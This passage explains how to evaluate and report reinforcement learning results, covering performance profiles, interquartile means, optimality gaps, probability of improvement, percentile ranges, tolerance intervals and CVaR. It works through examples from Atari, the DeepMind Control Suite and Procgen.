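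*A note on using performance and data profiles for training algorithms* (2017) points out that using ratios makes the curves depend strongly on which algorithms are compared. An example from *Probabilistic Performance Profiles for the Experimental Evaluation of Stochastic Algorithms* (Barreto, Bernardino and Barbosa, 2010) shows this. The table gives the cost of solving five problems with three algorithms, and lower is better.

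| Problem | Cost with a1 | Cost with a2 | Cost with a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | not solved | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Third | 1 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Fourth | 5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Fifth | 3 | 1 | 8 |

At τ = 1, a2's profile has a height of 40 percent and a3's has a height of zero, because a3 is never the best algorithm on any problem. If a1 is removed from the comparison, a3 becomes the best on three problems and its height rises to 60 percent, while a2's stays at 40 percent, although neither algorithm has changed.

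Barreto and colleagues addressed a different weakness, that the original profile treats each cost as a fixed number. At τ = 6, a2 solves 80 percent of the problems and a3 solves 60 percent, but changing their costs by less than 10 percent could completely alter this result. They replaced each cost with a probability distribution, so the height of the curve is the expected share of problems solved within the tolerance. With a standard deviation of 1 on every cost, the curves of a2 and a3 almost coincide between 4 and 7. On results from a 2009 competition with 15 runs per algorithm, accounting for randomness reversed the order of two algorithms at one tolerance.

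Their version can work with any distribution, but they assumed a normal one. That assumption fits poorly when runs either succeed or fail. A normal distribution with B's mean and standard deviation would put about 9 percent of runs above 100 and 7 percent below zero, where B has no runs.

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a profile that uses the observed scores instead of the ratios and the normal distribution. Adding a competitor therefore leaves the other curves unchanged, unless the normalisation depends on the competitors. Normalised scores also avoid a problem that *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) describes: a ratio to the best result can be undefined or misleading when results are zero or negative, as returns in reinforcement learning often are.

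### Interquartile mean, optimality gap and probability of improvement

When performance profiles cross, ranking the algorithms still requires a summary number. Agarwal and colleagues recommend three, each of which leaves out different information.

The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the runs of all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarter, and averages the rest. If no score is negative, the IQM is twice the area to the left of the profile curve between heights 0.25 and 0.75. A quarter of ten runs is 2.5, and rounding down to cut two runs from each end gives 59.0 for A and 54.0 for B.

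Other conventions give B a different score. *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that run on graphics processors, gives partial weight to a score that straddles a cutoff, which makes B's IQM 55.1. The formula that Omi and colleagues use for JumpStart averages only the scores between the first and third quartiles. With interpolated quartiles, it keeps four of B's runs and gives an IQM of 56.8. A's IQM is 59.0 under all three conventions. The convention makes little difference with 130 runs, but a paper that reports the IQM of a few runs on a single task should name the one it uses.

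The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target γ:

Optimality gap = the average over all runs of max(γ − score, 0)

The target is usually a normalised score of 1, and a smaller gap is better. In the invented example, a target of 60 points gives a gap of 2.4 for A and 18.0 for B. If there is no natural target, Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the gap for a range of targets.

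The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of another on a randomly chosen task. For each task, the researcher compares every run of the first algorithm with every run of the second, counts a tie as half a win, and divides by the number of pairs. If algorithm A beats algorithm B in 50 of 100 pairs on a task and ties one, the result for that task is 50.5 percent. The final figure is the average over tasks.

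| Measure | A | B | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQM | 59.0 | 54.0 | The lowest and highest quarter of runs |
| Optimality gap below 60 | 2.4 | 18.0 | Everything above 60 |
| Probability of improvement over the other | 50.5% | 49.5% | The size of each win or loss |

The IQM leaves out B's worst and best runs. It would still be 54.0 if the two worst had scored 0 instead of 5 and 8, or if the two best had scored 500. It is therefore no use to a company that wants to train many agents and keep the best one, or to anyone who has to avoid a failed run.

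Failures lower the IQM over a suite of games once they are common enough. Suppose an agent scores 0 on 12 of 26 games and 1 on the other 14. Its median over games is 1, the same as for an agent that never fails, while its IQM is 0.58. But if the agent scores 0 on only six games and 1 on the other 20, its IQM is also 1.

The IQM ignores half the runs but gives a steadier estimate than the median. For SPR on Atari 100k, the expected median differed by 0.05 between experiments with 3 and 100 runs, while the expected IQM differed by only 0.006. When scores follow a normal distribution, however, the mean has a smaller error than the IQM.

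The optimality gap doesn't count the part of a score above the target, so each of B's five highest runs counts the same as a run that scores exactly 60. If no run exceeds the target, the gap is the target minus the mean and adds no information beyond the mean. This happens on the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum normalised score is 1.

The probability of improvement counts a gain of 1 percent the same as a gain of 100 percent. An agent that always beats its rival on half the tasks and always loses on the other half gets 50 percent, the same as an exact copy of the rival. For normally distributed scores with equal spreads, 60 percent corresponds to a lead of about 0.36 standard deviations of a single run, and 70 percent to a lead of 0.74, so a method that is really better can still lose three runs out of ten.

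### What changed when Agarwal and colleagues re-analysed published results

Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to three benchmarks, mostly using individual runs from the original researchers. They also released rliable, a Python library that computes the profiles, the three measures and their intervals from a table of scores for each algorithm.

The M-IQN paper claimed a higher median for M-IQN than for Rainbow on the full Atari benchmark, with 55 games and 200 million frames per run. But the intervals for the two medians overlapped heavily, with three runs per game for M-IQN and five for Rainbow. Researchers also considered C51 a large improvement over DQN, but their intervals and profiles overlapped heavily when DQN used Adam, a newer optimiser. Overlap alone doesn't show that two algorithms are equally good, but the published point estimates were weaker evidence than they had seemed.

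The ranking of the Atari algorithms also depended on the measure, with some changing places between the median and the IQM, and others between these two and the optimality gap. Newer algorithms tended to have higher average scores but apparently did worse on games where they scored below human level. The mean was especially misleading for M-IQN and DreamerV2, which both had normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond. Over 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as human-level play on all the others.

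Agarwal and colleagues compared nine algorithms on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The papers behind eight of them had claimed an improvement over at least one of the others, usually because of higher mean scores on individual tasks. Agarwal and colleagues resampled the runs 200,000 times and ranked the algorithms each time. Most algorithms didn't consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on, and the intervals for their means overlapped widely. The researchers concluded that many of the reported gains were due to chance.

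Procgen is a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels, which tests whether agents can handle levels they haven't seen. UCB-DrAC trains agents on altered versions of the screen images, and PLR chooses which levels they practise on. With ten runs per game, the probability that UCB-DrAC improves on PLR was only 40 to 50 percent, although the UCB-DrAC paper had claimed an improvement. For several other claimed improvements, it was 50 to 70 percent. These figures alone don't refute the claims, because a method could win half the time by large margins and lose by small ones. But they do show that users who switch to the newer method often won't get a better run.

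The choice of normalisation also matters a lot on Procgen. Many papers divided each score by PPO's, which gave very high values on a few games, so those games dominated the mean. Agarwal and colleagues recommend instead rescaling each score using the game's estimated minimum and maximum.

### Adoption and criticism in 2025 and 2026

These tools are now common in new papers. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, describes the IQM with bootstrap intervals in its publication checklist as the "community accepted way" to get statistically significant results in reinforcement learning. *ANO* (2026) uses rliable for both Atari games and simulated robots, and *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports an IQM and a performance profile for Atari 100k. All three papers use five seeds. Researchers have adopted better summaries faster than they have moved to larger experiments,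 and an IQM from five seeds still needs to be reported with a confidence interval.

Researchers sometimes have to adapt the pooling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on modified versions of Atari games and averages the scores across each game's versions before calculating the IQM, so that games with more versions don't count more.

The most detailed recent criticism comes from Lim and colleagues, who object that the IQM removes whole games instead of unusual seeds. In their list of DIAMOND's 130 runs, the top 32 (about a quarter) include every run of Boxing, Krull, Breakout, Crazy Climber and Assault, so DIAMOND could double its scores on all five games without changing its IQM. Almost every run of games such as Private Eye and Seaquest falls into the lowest quarter, so small improvements on the hardest games don't change it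 either. This is a sound objection to calling the IQM a summary of the whole benchmark. A researcher who wants to discard only unusual seeds can trim the runs within each game before averaging over games, but Boxing and Krull will then dominate the result again.

Lim and colleagues also found that the usual plot of a profile makes poor results hard to see. Agents score below 0.75 on half of the games, but on an axis that runs from 0 to 8, those scores take up less than a tenth of the width. Agarwal and colleagues had suggested stretching the axis where most runs lie, which partly solves the problem, but the area under the curve then no longer equals the mean.

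As an alternative, Lim and colleagues split the 26 games into two halves by how well four earlier agents did on them, and took the harmonic mean of an agent's average scores on the two halves. A harmonic mean stays low if either value is low. DIAMOND had the highest overall mean, 1.46, but did worse than every baseline on the hard half. Its average on the easy half was 21 times its average on the hard half, which implies averages of roughly 2.8 and 0.13 and a harmonic mean of about 0.25.

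The split shows a weakness that is not visible in the overall mean. Rankings by the new measure deserve some caution, though, because Lim and colleagues introduced it together with their own agent, JEDI, which comes first on the harmonic mean but behind DIAMOND on the ordinary mean (1.36 to 1.46). The measure also depends on which older agents were used to define the two halves. Their paper reports both means, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

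Any average score across tasks depends on which tasks are included. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) compared DQN and Rainbow by IQM on different subsets of Atari games, with five seeds and bootstrap intervals, and found that the ranking could change dramatically with the subset. The intervals don't account for this because they describe the variation expected from new seeds on the same games.

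These tools also don't correct for selection. If a researcher enters only the best seeds, or the best checkpoint of every run, the entire profile shifts to the right and the IQM rises, and rliable can't detect the selection from the scores.

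## Showing how much runs differ, including the bad ones

The 95 percent confidence interval for algorithm B's mean ran from 27.6 to 77.2, but six of B's ten runs scored outside it, because the interval describes only the mean. If 100 runs gave the same mix of scores, the interval would narrow to about 46 to 59, and with 1,000 runs to about 50 to 54, but a single run of B would still have a 30 percent chance of scoring 12 or less.

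That reader needs to know the spread between runs, which more runs measure better but don't reduce. Learning-curve plots often confuse the two, because a shaded band can stand for either. These are some common bands for B:

| Band | Range for B | Runs inside, out of ten | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ± one standard error | 41.4 to 63.4 | 2 | Uncertainty about the mean |
| 95% confidence interval | 27.6 to 77.2 | 4 | Uncertainty about the mean |
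| Mean ± one standard deviation | 17.7 to 87.1 | 5 | Spread between runs |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 6.35 to 93.65 | 8 | Spread between runs |

If a caption mentions only "error bars" or a "shaded region", readers can't tell whether B is erratic. Patterson and colleagues advise against plotting standard errors because they amount to a confidence interval with a low confidence level. They recommend a measure of spread for readers who care how each agent behaves.

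### Why the standard deviation can hide failures

The most detailed data on spread come from Tanaka and Mahmood, who trained PPO and SAC, another algorithm for robot control, 100 times on each of 59 tasks, 48 from the DeepMind Control Suite and 11 from MuJoCo. PPO runs lasted 10 million steps and SAC runs 1 million. A run's score was the average return of all its training episodes, so slow learning lowered it as much as a poor final policy.

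Papers that report spread usually give a standard deviation, which summarises a normal distribution well. Tanaka and Mahmood applied the Shapiro-Wilk normality test to each set of 100 scores, and only about 32 percent of the sets were indistinguishable from a normal distribution at the 5 percent level. With 100 runs, the test also detects fairly mild departures, so not all of the other 68 percent are far from normal. But some had a long tail on one side, and others had two peaks.

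On pendulum-swingup, about 30 percent of PPO runs failed, scoring close to zero. All of these runs fell outside the band covering one standard deviation on either side of the mean.

A simplified version of the task shows why. Suppose 70 percent of runs score 1 and 30 percent fail and score 0. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.46, so the band runs from 0.24 to 1.16. It leaves out every failed run and extends above the highest possible score. The same happens whenever fewer than half of the runs fail, because the mean is then more than one standard deviation above zero.

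### The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile

Tanaka and Mahmood propose an interpercentile range instead, which is the distance between two percentiles of the scores. Theirs covers the middle 90 percent of runs and divides by the task's own range of scores:

Normalised range = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (task maximum − task minimum)

B's 5th percentile is 6.35 and its 95th is 93.65, so on a task scored from 0 to 100 its normalised range is 87 percent. A's 5th and 95th percentiles are 52.9 and 65.55, so its normalised range is 13 percent.

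The calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and a single outlier among 100 runs hardly changes the result. Failures affect the result once they make up more than about 5 percent of the runs. Tanaka and Mahmood admit they have no theoretical reason for choosing 90 percent, which is a compromise between covering most runs and not depending on the most extreme ones.

Dividing by a task's range of returns makes tasks comparable only if that range is fixed. On the DeepMind Control Suite it is always 0 to 1,000. MuJoCo tasks have no such limits, so Tanaka and Mahmood used the lowest and highest returns in their own experiments. Identical runs would therefore have different percentages in a paper whose agents performed better or worse.

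A narrow range isn't always good either, because an agent that never learns anything scores near zero every time. For this reason, when Tanaka and Mahmood compared the ranges of four algorithms on the 48 Control Suite tasks, they left out 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm had a 95th percentile below 200.

The same problem arises when researchers test whether a change makes an algorithm more reliable. Tanaka and Mahmood tested two ways of normalising the signals inside the agent's networks, and plotted the change in the range against the change in the median. A narrower range is an improvement if the median stays the same or rises, but if the median collapses, it means that more runs fail. For PPO, the normalisation usually narrowed the range with little drop in the median, or raised the median. For SAC, the range mostly stayed the same or widened.

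They suggest a range of 5 percent as a rough target, the largest they saw when training image-recognition networks. Image accuracy and robot-task returns are measured on different scales, so this is a loose guide, but none of the four algorithms came close to it on average.

### TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 at three percentiles

Two of those four algorithms, TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2, plan their actions with a learned model of the environment. Tanaka and Mahmood trained each one 100 times per task, for 500,000 steps per run, so their scores are directly comparable. The table gives averages over the 48 Control Suite tasks, as percentages of the maximum return.

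| Summary | TD-MPC, all of training | TD-MPC2, all of training | TD-MPC, last 100,000 steps | TD-MPC2, last 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 43.16 | 44.82 | 52.98 | 54.0 |
| Median | 39.82 | 40.72 | 48.60 | 50.23 |
| 5th percentile | 33.68 | 32.61 | 41.59 | 38.69 |

TD-MPC2 leads at the 95th percentile and the median but trails at the 5th percentile. Reporting only the upper percentile would make TD-MPC2 look like the best choice for everyone, including users who can't tolerate a bad run.

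But the differences are small, and the one at the 5th percentile could come from a single task. If about one run in twenty fails on a task, its 5th percentile can fall from a good score to nearly zero, and a drop of about 51 points on one task lowers a 48-task average by 1.07. Tanaka and Mahmood point to a pole-balancing task, cartpole-balance_sparse, where TD-MPC2's 5th-percentile run shows this kind of failure.

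The normalised ranges are stronger evidence that TD-MPC2 varies more than TD-MPC. They averaged 18.2 percent for TD-MPC2 and 12.0 percent for TD-MPC on the 21 tasks left after the exclusions.

PPO and SAC were the other two algorithms in this comparison. One trained for ten times as many steps as the other, so we can't tell from their scores which is better.

Sometimes all three percentiles give the same ranking. Tanaka and Mahmood also trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times on each of five Atari games. Rainbow's 5th percentile averaged 48.8 percent of the score range, above DQN's 95th percentile of 28.4 percent, so Rainbow would rank first by any of the three. Both algorithms still varied a lot from run to run, with normalised ranges of 14 and 17 percent.

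### Plotting whole runs

A percentile range doesn't show whether a bad run learned slowly, learned nothing or collapsed late in training. The usual plot can't show this either, because it averages all runs at each time step. On pendulum-swingup, the average curve passes between the successful runs and the failed ones and matches no individual run.

Tanaka and Mahmood highlight complete runs instead:

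1. Average each run's returns over the whole of training.
2. Sort the runs by this average.
3. Draw every learning curve in a faint colour.
4. Draw the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles boldly, with dotted lines for the two outer ones.

Each bold line shows the history of one real agent. Patterson and colleagues had already suggested plotting the median run this way. When they did so for DQN on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the median run's returns fluctuated far more than the mean curve, because averaging over runs had smoothed out instability that any user would experience.

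The highlighted run at the 5th percentile is only one example, and runs ranked near it may have failed differently, so the faint curves are worth keeping in the plot. Tanaka and Mahmood's Atari plots remain readable even with all 100 runs of two algorithms in one panel.

### Tolerance intervals

When scores are normally distributed and there are few runs, the interpolated 95th percentile is too low on average, and the 5th is too high by the same amount. The range between them averages 2.1 standard deviations with five runs and 2.6 with ten, instead of the true 3.3. An algorithm with five runs will therefore usually look more consistent than the same algorithm with 50.

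A tolerance interval is a range that contains, with a chosen level of confidence, at least a chosen share of all the runs an algorithm could produce. Patterson and colleagues recommend it for reporting spread and use a version that works for any distribution. This version starts from the sample percentiles and widens the range to allow for the limited number of runs.

The widest such interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. The confidence that it contains at least 90 percent of the distribution equals the chance that at least two of n runs land in the worst tenth:

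Confidence = 1 − 0.9^n − n × 0.1 × 0.9^(n − 1)

This reaches 95 percent at 46 runs. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* uses the same formula to set upper safety limits, and its table also gives 93 runs for covering 95 percent of the distribution. After n runs, the probability that the next run scores between the lowest and highest so far is (n − 1)/(n + 1), according to a formula in R Documentation's *tolIntNpar*, the manual page for a statistical function.

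| Runs | Confidence that lowest to highest contains 90% of the distribution | Chance that a new run lands between them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 67% |
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 20 | 61% | 90% |
| 30 | 82% | 94% |
| 46 | 95% | 96% |
| 100 | >99.9% | 98% |

With 46 runs, one can be 95 percent confident that the range from the lowest to the highest score covers at least 90 percent of the score distribution, but the part it misses could lie mostly at one end. It takes 72 runs to be 95 percent confident that the lowest score is below the true 5th percentile and the highest is above the true 95th.

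In one example, Patterson and colleagues use 50 runs of DQN, which is barely enough for a tolerance interval that covers 90 percent of the score distribution with 95 percent confidence. With 100 runs, the interval can leave out three extreme scores, while the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile leaves out ten.

Tanaka and Mahmood consider the correction an unnecessary complication that makes results harder to interpret. That is reasonable for experiments as large as theirs, where the two ranges usually differ little. It is less convincing for typical experiments of three to ten runs. The plain range looks precise there, but there are too few runs to compute a distribution-free tolerance interval for 90 percent of runs at the usual confidence level.

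Researchers can also use the lower end of a tolerance interval alone. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) varied how much stored experience DQN learns from at each step, with settings of 1, 8 and 32. More replay narrowed the interval and raised its lower end, so the worst runs improved. A higher average would not have shown this, because it could have come from the good runs getting better.

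### Measures of the lower tail

For some users, the bad runs matter more than the overall spread. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues therefore measure width and risk separately. For width, they use the interquartile range, the distance from the 25th percentile to the 75th. For risk, they use conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, which is the average of the worst scores:

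CVaR at level α = the average of all scores at or below the α-quantile

CVaR averages the lowest scores in the same way that a top-k average uses the highest. For the worst 30 percent of ten runs, it is the mean of the three lowest scores, which is 53.7 for A and 8.3 for B. B therefore trails A by 45 points on this measure, although it leads by 26 points on the top-3 average.

Chan and colleagues apply both measures across training runs, which matters to someone who will retrain the algorithm, and across episodes of a finished policy, which matters to a company that has already chosen one.

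One measure of risk within a run uses the drawdown, which is the drop from the highest score so far. An agent that peaks at 80 and ends at 20 has a final drawdown of 60 points.

The algorithm with the best median was not always the most reliable. Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several MuJoCo tasks. SAC and TD3 had the highest medians and were about equal, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. After training, both did relatively poorly on the measures of variation between episodes.

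On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had a significantly higher median than IQN, while IQN did better on many of the reliability measures, though not always significantly. Each game had only five runs, so the interquartile range is just the gap between the second-lowest and second-highest scores. A single failed run therefore doesn't affect the interquartile range, but it does count toward CVaR.

Chan and colleagues divide most of the measures by the algorithm's own performance, because variation tends to grow with scores. Tanaka and Mahmood divide by the range of the task. If an algorithm's scores and their spread both double, its variability stays the same under the first method but doubles under the second, so researchers have to state which one they use.

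*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses these measures to study how the choice of reward affects the reliability of agents trained to defend computer networks. It takes the interquartile range across runs, averaged over training, and applies CVaR to repeated evaluations of the finished policies. An average score would be a poor guide here because a defender that usually works can still let a serious attack through.

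A measure of the lower tail can't include failures that didn't occur in the sample. On PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, Patterson and colleagues found that about 5 percent of DQN runs scored very badly. At that rate, a set of ten runs will include none of these failures 60 percent of the time, and the algorithm will then look both better and steadier than it is. As with the 95th percentile, it takes 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

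Researchers can also remove failures without meaning to. Patterson and colleagues saw rare but catastrophic DQN runs in nearly every environment they tested. On LunarLander some agents flew off into space, and on CliffWorld a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. An interquartile mean over the runs of one task leaves these agents out.

A time limit on episodes has a similar effect. On Mountain Car, an agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the top, so with a limit of 200 steps, no episode can score below −200. Patterson and colleagues ran an algorithm called EQRC with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The short limits made its average look better and its runs look much more alike.

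### What to show with five runs

Five runs are too few to estimate a 5th or 95th percentile, because on average a third of new runs will fall outside the range of the first five, half of them below the lowest score. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that their method depends on the number of runs and that it suits large language models less well because a single run takes so much computation. But they argue that even with five runs, an interpercentile range reflects the observed scores more faithfully than a standard deviation.

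Showing all five scores is better still, and takes no more space than a mean with an error bar. For example, a reader who sees DIAMOND's five Breakout scores can tell that the best run scored two and a half times as much as the worst, and can calculate any summary statistic. A figure can show all five runs as thin learning curves. For a suite of 26 games, a table of all 130 scores fits in an appendix.

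With several dozen runs or more, a paper can replace the list with the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. B leads A at the 95th percentile, but their medians are almost equal, and B's 5th percentile is 6.35 against A's 52.9. Readers who see all three can tell that B suits only those who can train it several times and discard the failures, whereas the 95th percentile alone would make B look clearly better. All three percentiles have to come from every run of the same configuration, because discarding bad runs also raises the 5th percentile and makes the algorithm look safe.
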